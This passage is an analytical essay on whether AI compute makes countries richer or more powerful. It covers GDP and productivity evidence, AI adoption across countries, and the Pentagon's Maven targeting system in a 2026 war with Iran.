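GDP rises by more than productivity because firms also invest more. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that by 2030 GDP would be 1.6, 8.3 or 32 percent larger than without AI, depending on the scenario.

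*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) puts new experimental results into Acemoglu's formula. It multiplies 19.9 percent of tasks by a productivity gain of 175.1 percent and a labour share of 57 percent, for a total gain of about 20 percent over ten years. This calculation omits the share of those tasks worth automating, which Acemoglu put at 23 percent. Including it lowers the gain to 4.6 percent, still seven times his estimate.

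Acemoglu made his estimate before AI agents could do much. In October 2026 he acknowledged that they had arrived faster than he expected, but maintained that firms were slow to use them in production, according to a revised version of *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025). In a July essay, reprinted in Chinese by Huxiu as *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026), he still expected AI to be able to take over less than 5 percent of work within ten years.

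For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The experts disagreed mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, but annual American economic growth of only 2.5 percent. Some economists pointed out that power plants, data centres and robotic factories take years to build.

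### The boost from building

So far, data-centre construction is the easiest effect of AI to find in the national accounts. GDP equals consumption, investment, government purchases and exports, minus imports. If an American company spends an extra $100 billion on servers and $70 billion of that goes to foreign suppliers, the purchase directly adds only $30 billion to American GDP.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga made this correction for the first three quarters of 2025. Their figures cover all computing equipment and software because the accounts do not separate out AI.

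| 2025 | GDP growth (annual rate) | Points from tech investment, minus imports | Points from consumer spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | −0.6% | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Second quarter | 3.8% | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| Third quarter | 4.3% | 0.2 | 2.4 |

Technology investment accounted for about a fifth of growth on average, a large share for something that makes up about 4 percent of the economy, but much smaller than the headline figures. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, had attributed 92 percent of the growth in demand in the first half of the year to such investment. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis put its contribution over the three quarters at about one percentage point, or almost 40 percent of growth, according to Epoch AI.

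Subtracting imports may slightly understate AI's contribution to growth, because the price of an imported Nvidia chip includes profit for an American company, and the national accounts may not record all of that profit as American income. Carpinelli and colleagues also measured the output of the technology industries, which captures sales by existing data centres as well as the building of new ones. By that measure, technology accounted for about 40 percent of growth in the first half of 2025.

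Much of the spending on hardware goes to Taiwan. Taiwan's share of American imports of servers, processors and related parts rose from 27 percent in January 2023 to 53 percent in July 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*.

Investment has since grown much larger. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up four companies' own plans for 2026: $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. These total $720–740 billion, up from about $640 billion in January. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the spending of five companies at up to $828 billion. Not all of this money is spent on AI or stays in the United States.

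Investment adds to growth only while it is rising. If the four companies spent the same amount again in 2027, they would still add chips, but their investment would contribute nothing to that year's growth. The spending makes a country richer in the long run only if the finished data centres earn more than they cost.

AI chips currently seem to earn back their cost. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a cabinet of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips costs $4.5 million, including its share of the building, plus about $190,000 a year to run. In October 2025, cloud companies advertised such cabinets for rent at $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year, so a busy one would pay for itself in about a year, even with some discounts. But some of the customers are AI companies training their next models, which is recorded as research investment. Their payments show that they expect AI to be profitable, but don't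 show that the rest of the economy has become more productive.

### The boost from using

GDP includes a chatbot subscription directly when a person buys it, but when a car factory buys one, GDP rises only if the factory makes more or better cars with the same resources, or frees resources that someone else puts to use. The argument that chips are a source of national wealth depends mainly on these productivity gains, which take longer to appear.

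The evidence is best for programmers, who were among the first to use agents heavily. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes each developer submitted doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is good evidence that AI can increase one kind of output without an obvious loss of quality, although developers under such an order can also raise the count by splitting their work into smaller changes.

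Demirer, Musolff and Yang traced AI's effect from coding to finished software, in a study that MIT Sloan described in September 2026. AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but releases of finished software by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match. The bottleneck formula can reproduce the 30 percent rise in releases if coding has a weight of 36 percent in producing a release and all the other work stays the same. Under those assumptions, 2.8 times as much coding yields 1.3 times as many releases. The other work includes deciding what to build, testing it and finding people who want it.

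Software is close to a best case for AI, because computers can check much of the work. If nearly tripling activity there raises the number of finished products by 30 percent, smaller gains seem likely in hospitals or construction, at least until firms reorganize.

National productivity figures have not jumped either. Zhao, in *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来*, describes a September 2026 discussion between Furman and Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist and one of Korinek's co-authors. Total factor productivity showed no marked acceleration, and unemployment was 4.1 percent. McCrory argued that firms first have to spend heavily on reorganizing their data and procedures, so productivity may stagnate or fall before it rises. He estimated, based on how much time Anthropic's models save users on tasks, that American labour productivity could eventually grow 1.8 percentage points a year faster.

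That would be a very large change, about 20 percent more output per hour after ten years. McCrory's employer sells the product, and time saved on a task is not the same as extra output, as the programmers' results show. But his explanation for the delay is reasonable, since factories took decades to reorganize around electricity. It also makes the claim hard to test for now, because we would expect weak productivity growth whether a revolution is coming slowly or not at all.

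### American and Chinese revenue

American AI companies take in far more revenue than Chinese ones. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was approaching $45 billion by May. In the prospectus for its Hong Kong listing, the Chinese developer MiniMax reported revenue of $53 million for the first nine months of 2025. Anthropic was taking in that much about every two days by the end of that year.

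Comparing Anthropic with MiniMax exaggerates the difference between the United States and China. MiniMax is a small company, while companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance sell AI as part of much larger businesses, as do Google and Meta. None of these four publishes figures that would allow a clean national comparison. Still, the gap between Anthropic and MiniMax is far wider than the gap between the two countries in compute or model quality.

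Lower prices partly explain why Chinese AI companies earn less than American ones. In May 2026, Moonshot charged $4 for a million tokens of output from Kimi K2.6, while OpenAI charged 7.5 times as much for GPT-5.5. At Moonshot's price, a Chinese company that sold as many tokens as OpenAI would earn less than a seventh as much. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI keeps about half the price as gross profit, while Moonshot sells close to cost.

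Revenue therefore reflects what a country earns from selling AI well, but is a poor guide to what it gains from using it. A Chinese factory that gets a nearly equal model for a fraction of the price saves the difference, but that saving doesn't help Moonshot pay for its next chips.

### Who collects the gains?

Gains from AI can go to the companies that make the chips, own them, develop the models or use the results, which may all be in different countries. Suppose an American company owns a GB200 cabinet in Malaysia and rents it to an Indonesian firm for $6.6 million a year. Taiwan earned money from making the processors, and Nvidia from designing them. Malaysia earns at most the $190,000 a year spent on running the cabinet, apart from taxes and the original construction work. Most of the rent goes to the American owner, and Indonesia gains whatever the computing is worth to it beyond the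 rent.

The largest gain from AI can go to its users. Epoch AI estimates that an hour's debugging costs $50 to $100 when a software engineer does it and $1 to $10 when GPT-5 does. If a user pays $10 for a task that would have cost $50, the seller receives $10 and the user saves $40. The user's country is then $40 richer, even if it owns no chips, provided the engineer finds equally valuable work elsewhere.

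A shortage of chips would shift the gains towards chip owners. Epoch AI found that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them was growing 3.4-fold. The price of renting AI chips rose by around 30 percent in early 2026. If the price of that debugging task rose to $45, the user would save only $5. But better methods let cheaper models do the same work, so the price of a given task may fall even while the best models become more expensive.

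Ownership would also matter much more if AI replaced labour on a large scale. *AI and the Economy* (Zeytoon-Nejad, 2026) describes AI as both capital and "synthetic labor", and the wages of such labour go to whoever owns it. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, American GDP is 32 percent larger by 2030, but labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent. If income without AI is 100, workers earn 60. With AI, income is 132 and workers earn 59.4, so owners of capital receive the entire gain. If foreigners owned the AI in such a country, its GDP could boom while its residents became hardly any richer.

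So far, foreign sales of computing are a small part of the American economy. Exports of computer services, which include cloud computing and much besides AI, ran at an annual rate of $82 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to Carpinelli and colleagues. That is about 0.25% of American GDP.

### A growth gap that would count as evidence

If compute makes countries richer, growth should speed up more in countries with more compute per worker than in similar countries with less. The scenarios for 2030 suggest how large the difference might be. If the United States followed the substantial scenario and other rich countries followed the modest one, the American lead in annual growth would be about 1.1 percentage points larger than otherwise. If the United States followed the extreme scenario, it would be 4.4 points larger.

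Even a gap of one percentage point in growth would take several years to show clearly, because American growth swung from −0.6 to 4.3 percent within 2025. The gap would also have to appear in output per hour, excluding data-centre construction, because a country can raise its GDP for a while by building almost anything.

Germany, Japan and France are better comparisons for the United States than China is, because they are rich, have little AI compute and can rent American models. China still grows faster than the United States by official figures, but it did so long before either country had many AI chips, and a property slump and tariffs have affected its growth since. The American economy was already outgrowing those of Germany, Japan and France, so the test is whether its productivity lead widens, including in industries that use AI equally in all four countries. If the lead widened only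 where American firms used AI more, their greater use of AI would explain it better than the country's greater share of compute.

AI has not yet created a visible gap in wealth between the countries that have it and those that don't. The United States has most of the world's AI compute, but its total factor productivity has not clearly accelerated. The most conspicuous growth has been in Taiwan, whose economy grew by more than 7 percent in 2025, largely because of its exports of chips and servers.

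## Does wide use of AI matter more than inventing it?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a state rises when it spreads a general-purpose technology through its whole economy faster than its rivals, whether or not it invented the technology.

Ding argues against the "leading sector" theory, under which a state rises when it dominates innovation in a new, fast-growing industry, such as cotton textiles in eighteenth-century Britain. He compares it with his own theory in *How Embracing New Technologies Defines Great Powers*, an interview with the Brussels think tank ECIPE. Under the leading sector theory, the benefits come almost at once and in one or two industries, so a government should cultivate its best scientists and keep their discoveries from leaking abroad. Ding argues that the benefits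 come decades later and in nearly every industry, which would mean a government should train large numbers of ordinary engineers.

The delay occurs because each industry has to reorganize before it gains much. When American factories first adopted electricity, many replaced the central steam engine with an electric motor that drove all the machines through the old shafts and belts. Later they gave each group of machines its own motor. The large savings came only when every machine had its own motor and owners could rearrange the whole factory. By Ding's account, about four decades passed between the electric dynamo and the boost to American productivity.

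### Three industrial revolutions

Britain overtook the Netherlands and France in productivity during the first industrial revolution, but Ding doubts that its inventors made the difference, since France produced many of the major breakthroughs. Cheap coal doesn't explain it either, because the Dutch had it too by the time iron machinery began to spread. Britain's advantage was that more of its people understood applied mechanics and could put machines to use in one trade after another. Many had learned the subject at evening lectures and mechanics' institutes. This case alone doesn't show which of the two theories is right, because Britain led in cotton as well as in the use of machinery.

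The second industrial revolution separates the effects of invention and wide use more clearly. Between 1870 and 1913, Germany dominated the chemical industry, especially synthetic dyes, and the best American chemists went to German universities for their doctorates. But American schools such as MIT turned industrial chemistry into a general discipline, chemical engineering, which their graduates applied to petroleum and food preservation as well as dyes. Machine tools and interchangeable parts spread through American manufacturing at the same time. American productivity overtook Britain's, but Germany's never did. Cheap resources and a huge home market also helped American firms, but Germany's lead in chemistry did not give it the lead in the wider economy.

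Ding uses Japan as an example of a country whose rise stopped. In EIG's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), an interview with a Washington research group, he says that Japanese productivity rose from around 30 percent of the American level to within 5 percent of it. Japanese companies led the world in consumer electronics and some semiconductor components. But American firms adopted computers more widely, especially in services, and the United States pulled ahead again in the 1990s. Ding attributes this largely to training. Japan's education ministry tried to control the software engineering curriculum centrally, and strict immigration rules kept foreign programmers out, while American universities set their own courses and American companies hired from all over the world.

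In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews with a reply from Ding, David Kang thinks that Japan was too small to catch up and too complacent to reform. Ding answers that at its peak Japan had about 85 percent of America's GDP per head and 71 percent of its total GDP. These figures cannot both use the same prices. With half the population and 85 percent of the output per head, Japan's economy would have been about 43 percent as large as America's, so the 71 percent probably reflects the strong yen of the time. Kang's point about size is therefore a good one, but size does not explain why Japanese productivity stopped catching up. Japan's case is also limited as evidence because American companies had led in inventing computers and software as well. It shows that dominating consumer electronics was not enough, but not that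 a country can do without inventing the general-purpose technology.

Ding gives some evidence from outside the three cases. By 1970 the Soviet Union spent a larger share of its national product on research than any other country, but its planned economy was bad at spreading the results. He also cites research in which patents and research spending predicted long-run productivity growth less well than signs of use, such as the number of books published about a technology.

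Daniel Drezner objects that Ding's theory works only in retrospect, because nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose. Twenty-five years ago, many people expected nanotechnology to be one. Ding replies that patents give an early indication, and that those citing machine learning come from a wider range of fields than those citing biotechnology. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen make a more damaging criticism, that Ding identifies good training systems by their results. Ding concedes that he has specified only what an effective system does, not what it looks like, and that its form has changed from evening lectures to computer science degrees. Without that specification, it is hard to say beforehand which country's schools suit AI best.

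### Which countries use AI most?

Ding dates the current AI revolution to 2012, when an image-recognition program called AlexNet showed the power of deep learning. He does not expect AI to have a large effect on productivity in any country before 2030. For now, evidence for his theory has to come from figures on AI use, which vary greatly depending on who is surveyed and what counts as use.

Until November 2025, the US Census Bureau asked businesses of all sizes whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. The share that said yes rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). The Bureau then asked about use in "any of its business functions" instead, and the share jumped to about 17 percent. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reproduces the results since then, which reached 24.6 percent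 in early October 2026. That month an executive order required the Bureau to call the technology "Super Intelligence" (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The new wording seems to have made little difference, as the next two results were 24.2 and 25.0 percent.

Senior executives give much higher figures. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69 percent of firms used AI. The American figure was 78 percent, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*. Payment data give an American figure somewhere in between. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) notes that 55.9 percent of businesses using the payment company Ramp bought an AI product in September 2026, though Ramp's customers may not be typical.

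*Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) offers some reasons for such differences. Large firms, which use AI more, seem to be overrepresented among the executives surveyed, and the executives answer questions about their own use of AI before those about their firm's. The results also differ in Germany, where 65 percent of firms use AI according to the executives but only 26 percent according to the European Union's official survey. Comparing countries using figures from different surveys is therefore almost worthless, so each row of this table uses one survey or two closely matched ones.

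| What counts as use | Date | United States | Other countries | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm uses AI to produce goods or services | Early 2025 | 7% | EU 4%, Sweden 9% | Bick and colleagues |
| Executive reports any current use by the firm | Winter 2025–26 | 78% | Germany 65%, Australia 59% | Yotzov and colleagues, NBER |
| Worker uses generative AI for the job | Early 2026 | 43% | Britain 36%, Italy 26% | Bick and colleagues |
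| Share of all working hours spent using it | Early 2026 | 5.2% | About half as much in Britain and Sweden, under a third in Germany | Bick and colleagues |

The United States leads in most of these comparisons, and its lead is larger in how much people use AI than in whether they use it at all. This fits Ding's view, since he cares about intensive use. But some small countries compete well. More than 35 percent of firms in Denmark, Finland and Sweden used AI for some purpose in early 2025, about the level that Bick and colleagues project for American firms under the same definition.

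Microsoft ranks countries differently, by the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI. In the first quarter of 2026, that share was 70.1 percent in the United Arab Emirates, according to Digital Watch's *Worldwide AI adoption surges, new report shows*. The newsletter 1440 puts it at 63.4 percent in Singapore and 31.3 percent in the United States, which ranked 21st. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62 percent of Americans were using generative AI by May 2026, about twice Microsoft's figure, though only a quarter of those users did so daily. Microsoft's ranking may still be roughly right, but it counts occasional users the same as people who work with AI all day.

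### Does China have a diffusion deficit?

China and the United States may well be about level in the share of people who use generative AI. China had 602 million users at the end of 2025, more than double the number a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026). That was 42.8 percent of its whole population, including children and the elderly. If nearly all the users were among the roughly 960 million people in China aged 15 to 64, their share of that group would be above 60 percent. In a 2025 survey, 54.6 percent of working-age Americans used generative AI. The newsletter China Innovation Watch concludes from this that China is behind, but it compares working-age Americans with China's whole population. A survey by S&P Global (2026) put China's share at 89 percent, though it covered only adults who were online.

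The number of people who use AI is a poor measure of its economic use. China Innovation Watch reports that 76 percent of Chinese users use AI mainly to get questions answered, and 10.8 percent use it to generate code. Citi's *AI Transition* (2026) describes chatbot use in China as broad but shallow. There seems to be no survey of Chinese firms comparable to the American and European ones, so the comparison that matters most to Ding's theory cannot be made.

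Ding believes that China invents technology well but spreads it poorly, which he calls a "diffusion deficit". In his view, it trails the United States by a long way in using cloud computing and industrial software. His best-known figure is that in 2020 and 2021, the United States had 159 universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, while China had 29. He treats having one such researcher as a low bar for being able to train an average AI engineer. China also had less than half as many AI papers with authors from both industry and universities. In October 2025, he still thought the United States was well placed to win the race to spread AI. He is also wary of Chinese announcements, and suspects that some hospitals that say they have adopted DeepSeek's models want publicity.

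The university count is weak evidence for such a large conclusion. It is five years old, it doesn't measure how many engineers each university trains, and a paper at a research conference is a better sign of invention than of use. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) says China has a large pool of skilled AI engineers, which Ding thinks it lacks. The figures for cloud computing and software are more relevant, because firms that have never moved their records onto modern software will find it harder to let an AI agent use those records.

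Those who rate China higher point to policy, factories and price. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Congress that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology across many sectors, through a programme called "AI Plus", and are not aiming for human-level AI. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a working paper for a congressional commission on China, argues that open-weight models make it cheap to put AI into factories, logistics networks and robots. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* puts the United States ahead in software and agents, and China ahead in "physical AI", meaning AI in machines. Some prominent Americans want to copy the Chinese approach. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that Mike Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, asks whether the United States is "racing toward the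 wrong finish line". It also cautions that the two countries' different aims do not settle which is better able to put AI into wide use.

Ding and these writers agree that wide use of AI matters but disagree about how good China is at it. China's strength in robots does not refute Ding, because Japan in the 1980s also had superb factories and a backward service sector. Manufacturing makes up about a quarter of Chinese output, so if AI raised productivity by 20 percent in manufacturing alone, the whole economy would gain about 5 percent, as much as if every industry gained 5 percent. China's factories are a large advantage only if AI helps them much more than it helps offices, shops and hospitals, but so far AI agents have been most useful for work done on a computer.

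Cheap open-weight models are the stronger argument for a Chinese advantage in using AI, because they lower the cost of AI for every firm, in services as well as manufacturing. But American firms can download them too, so they remove China's disadvantage in the price and quality of models without giving it an advantage in using them.

### Will agents spread faster than machine tools did?

A factory owner in 1900 had to buy machines and train people to run them, whereas an AI agent can use the software a firm already has and take instructions in plain language. If agents need few specialists, a broad base of engineers matters less and four decades is too long an estimate. Ding partly agrees, telling EIG that with agents, adoption may be "more of just an effective communication exercise", though he expects firms will still have to reorganize and people will have to monitor the systems.

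Use of AI has spread quickly. According to China Innovation Watch, 54.6 percent of people used generative AI about three years after it reached the mass market, compared with 19.7 percent for personal computers at the same stage. The comparison favors AI, since an early computer cost weeks of wages and a chatbot runs free on a phone that people already own.

Bick and colleagues found that workers used AI considerably more when their employer encouraged it and provided the tools, but that training did not predict use. This more directly supports the idea that agents need less retraining, at least for the simple uses common in early 2026, but it does not show that firms can skip reorganizing. The executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for only 1.5 hours a week on average, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years.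 Most of these firms resemble the early electric factories that installed a new motor but kept the old shafts.

Unlike electric motors, agents might do some of the reorganizing themselves, by moving old records into new systems or rewriting outdated software. But a hospital would still need doctors and regulators to accept the result. Breadth of use is therefore a poor test of whether AI is breaking the historical pattern. A better test is whether the share of working hours that involve AI, or that agents replace, rises well above the American 5.2 percent within a few years, and whether the firms using AI then produce more.

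### Wide use needs chips too

Defenders of compute can also accept everything Ding says about diffusion and reply that wider use makes chips more valuable, because every added user needs inference. How much this matters depends on what people do with AI. Suppose every worker in China and the United States used it during the same eight hours, and each H100-equivalent produced 750 tokens a second, the rate from Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.6.

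| Tokens per worker per day | Chips China would need | Chips the United States would need |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (several chatbot questions) | 0.3 million | 0.07 million |
| 100,000 (an hour's coding task, low end) | 3.4 million | 0.7 million |
| 1 million (an hour's coding task, high end) | 34 million | 7.4 million |

China's 2 million H100-equivalents could run a chatbot for every worker, with some left over, but not an agent for every worker that does an hour's work a day. The United States could run such agents for all its workers, though by the high estimate this would take half of its 14 million H100-equivalents. China's larger workforce is an advantage in most measures of power, but a disadvantage here because equipping it takes more chips.

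Better methods will ease the shortage. If the number of agents that each H100-equivalent can support keeps growing 1.8-fold a year, China's current stock could meet even the highest of these demands in about five years. Most workers will not need that much, and smaller models can handle many tasks, though demand may grow along with capacity.

The European evidence suggests that owning few chips has not yet limited AI use in countries that can rent them. Bick and colleagues found that differences in the workforce and in the mix of industries and firms accounted for about half of the gap in AI use between American and European workers. Adding whether employers encouraged AI use accounted for nearly all of it. A German firm that uses little AI can already rent American computing power, so more data centres in Germany would not by themselves lead it to use more. A chip shortage could limit a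 Chinese firm's use, however, if export controls stop its suppliers from getting enough chips.

The United States both uses AI widely and owns many of the chips, so it is a poor test of which matters more. Sweden, Denmark and Finland would be a better test, because their firms use AI about as widely as American firms do but own few of the chips. If their productivity keeps pace with America's over the next decade, Ding will have a good case that access to compute is enough. If their productivity falls behind even though their firms use AI as intensively, ownership will look more important than he allows.

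## Does AI superiority win wars?

The 2026 war with Iran is an early test of whether AI superiority wins wars. On February 28, the United States, which has most of the world's AI chips, joined Israel in attacking Iran, which has very few. American forces used AI to choose and plan their strikes, and on the first day the attackers killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Nine months later, Iran was still attacking ships and American forces around the Persian Gulf.

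### From camera feeds to a strike order

The Pentagon's main AI system in the war was the Maven Smart System, software built by the data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 because its drones were filming far more than its analysts could watch. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains how it works.

Maven gathers drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents and puts them on one map. In 2024 the American command for the Middle East was feeding it data from 179 sources. Computer-vision models search the images for objects such as vehicles and draw a yellow box around each possible target, which an analyst confirms or rejects. Another algorithm ranks the aircraft and other weapons within reach by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user picks one, orders the strike from the same screen and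 watches the result. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a paper from the London defence institute RUSI, adds that AI tools can estimate civilian harm and assess damage, and that it remains unclear how closely people supervised each of these tasks in Iran.

Much of the gain comes from sparing people clerical work. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an American army corps using Maven matched the best targeting team of the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. This is close to what Hendrycks and colleagues mean by turning capital into labour, although targeting errors in an exercise don't kill anyone, as they can in war.

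Maven's language model, Anthropic's Claude, let officers question the data in ordinary language, looked for patterns across thousands of detections and suggested courses of action. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that commanders could ask for a list of radar stations or missile batteries ranked by importance, and that after a strike the system could read the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. An unnamed intelligence official told the journalist Katrina Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times as fast and that language models added a fivefold gain.

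### Thirteen thousand targets

The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war and more than 13,000 in 38 days. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the second figure for the first month, but the official counts rule that out. US Central Command (CENTCOM) had counted only 11,000 targets by March 28, and its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), reissued throughout the war, first gave 13,000 on April 6. The mistake may come from an April 1 announcement, which Kurdistan24's *CENTCOM* (2026) reports as 12,300 targets and 13,000 combat flights.

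| Day of the war | Targets struck so far | Average per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000+ | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1,250+ | 250 |
| 13 | about 6,000 | 430 |
| 29 | 11,000+ | 310 |
| 33 | 12,300+ | 325 |
| 38 | 13,000+ | 140 |

These figures are rounded minimums, so the daily averages are rough, but the first day was clearly exceptional. American planners had watched Iran for decades, and many of the first thousand targets had presumably been on their lists for years. General Dan Caine, the senior American officer, said that more than 4,000 of the 13,000 targets emerged during the fighting, according to LatestLY. That is about 105 a day, which is probably a better measure of what fast targeting added than the total is.

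CSIS describes the first day as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, made a smaller claim, that it was nearly double the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, as Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports. Both can be roughly right if the first describes how fast staff can prepare targets and the second how many they hit. A simple rule connects the two:

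targets struck per day = the smaller of (targets staff can prepare) and (targets the available weapons can hit)

Suppose staff can prepare 200 targets a day and the air force can hit 400. If AI lets the staff prepare 2,000, the number struck only doubles. Better software then adds nothing unless the air force gets more aircraft and bombs. The American figures look similar. Manson's book puts Maven's pace at up to 5,000 targets in a day, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). That is nearly fifteen times the average number struck per day. The number struck stayed close to the number of flights, at about one target per flight.

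### The war after nine months

The two governments signed a memorandum in June that was supposed to end the war. By November 23 talks had stalled and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the spring, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). The United States was blockading Iran's ports, and Iran claimed control of the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for much of the world's oil. On November 21 Iran had attacked Bahrain, injuring two people and setting fire to an industrial site. Khamenei's son had succeeded him. President Trump and his vice president acknowledged that the war had probably contributed to their party's defeats in the November elections.

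Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Maven can find more targets, but it does not assess whether hitting them will make Iran give way. The United States could prepare targets faster than ever, but by July Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted.

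John Arquilla, a longtime defence analyst, is harsher. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, Arquilla (2026) argues that strategic air power failed yet again, even with AI to help it, and blames the air force's obsession with tempo. He calculates that 500 targets a day leave just under three minutes to consider each. That is right if one team considers them one after another, but twenty teams working in parallel would have nearly an hour for each, and planners had studied many of the targets beforehand. His historical argument is stronger. If bombing alone has usually failed to break governments, the war mainly shows that AI did not fix an old weakness of air power. It is weaker evidence of what AI can do for armies that have to take and hold ground.

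American commanders consider the operations in Iran a success. Cooper says the United States achieved its military objectives in under forty days by degrading Iran's ability to project power beyond its borders. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by the air force officer Patricia Brennan, also reports his claim that AI did in seconds work that had taken hours or days. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads the air force's special operations, says AI got threat warnings to the cockpit in two or three seconds instead of twenty or thirty minutes. A plane flying at 500 kilometres an hour covers more than 200 kilometres in 25 minutes and about 350 metres in two and a half seconds, so the faster warnings plausibly saved aircraft, though nobody can count how many.

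Craig Jones, who studies war at Newcastle University, told Fortune (2026) that the opening attack would have been "impossible, or almost impossible" to carry out in that way without AI. He means the speed and number of the strikes, and he is probably right about that.

Cooper's claim is compatible with Feldstein's, because a campaign can badly damage an enemy's forces and still leave it able to mine a strait, which takes little technology. On December 3 Iran announced that another tanker had hit a mine, while Trump wrote that America was "kicking the hell out of Iran", according to CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz*. Trump credited the naval blockade, a method much older than AI, which had by then turned back 163 commercial vessels.

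The war with Iran is good evidence that superiority in AI is not enough to win. It is much weaker evidence about how much AI adds, because the United States would have dominated Iran's skies without it. AI might matter more between equals, where a few seconds' warning could decide which air force survives the first week. The war also did not test more extreme possibilities, such as AI breaking codes or inventing weapons.

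### What the chips contributed

The language model used in the Iran campaign could have run on very few chips. Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* reports that peak use of Maven rose by 4,425 percent during the campaign and at one point reached about 20 billion tokens a day. If Maven has about 80,000 users, as CSIS estimates, that is an average of 250,000 tokens a day per user, as much as a civilian uses when writing code heavily with AI.

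Producing 20 billion tokens in a day means producing about 230,000 a second. Epoch AI estimated that the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 generates 750 tokens a second for each H100-equivalent. At that rate, about 310 H100-equivalents could have produced the 20 billion tokens in a day, or about 930 could have done so in eight hours. The United States has around 14 million H100-equivalents. Claude may need more computation than Kimi, and these estimates exclude computer vision and model training, but even a hundred times as many chips would be less than 1 percent of the national stock.

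At the $30 per million output tokens that OpenAI charged for GPT-5.5, the busiest day would have cost $600,000, compared with around $2 million for a single Tomahawk cruise missile.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, says his "biggest fear" is whether the department can keep up with demand for computing. Secret work has to run on secure networks, and he wants more capacity at every level of classification. Building that capacity takes money, security clearances and time, so a military can run short of computing even when its country's companies own millions of chips.

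The other ingredients are harder to buy quickly. Maven depends on satellites and drones for its data, and CENTCOM lists bombers, fighters, tankers, submarines and aircraft carriers among the forces involved. Striking the targets also requires enough munitions. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reports that Stanley admitted the war showed a need to plan operations against a 90-day picture of the munitions inventory. If Iran had acquired a thousand H100s and a copy of Maven, it could have made better lists of American targets, but it would still have had few ways to see most of them and even fewer ways to hit them.

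Bad data can make a fast system dangerous. On the first day, a strike hit a girls' school in the southern city of Minab, killing 156 civilians by O'Connor's count and more than 170 by Klare's. Klare cites a preliminary American assessment that intelligence maps still showed the site as part of a military base long after it had become a school. Officials told the *New York Times* that the likely cause was human error, not new technology. RUSI agrees that people were at fault, while Arquilla blames both man and machine, since nobody checked the old data against recent satellite images.

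More compute could have helped here, because computer vision can easily compare every target with the latest image. But Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely request such features and so don't get them.

### Maven's first years in Somalia

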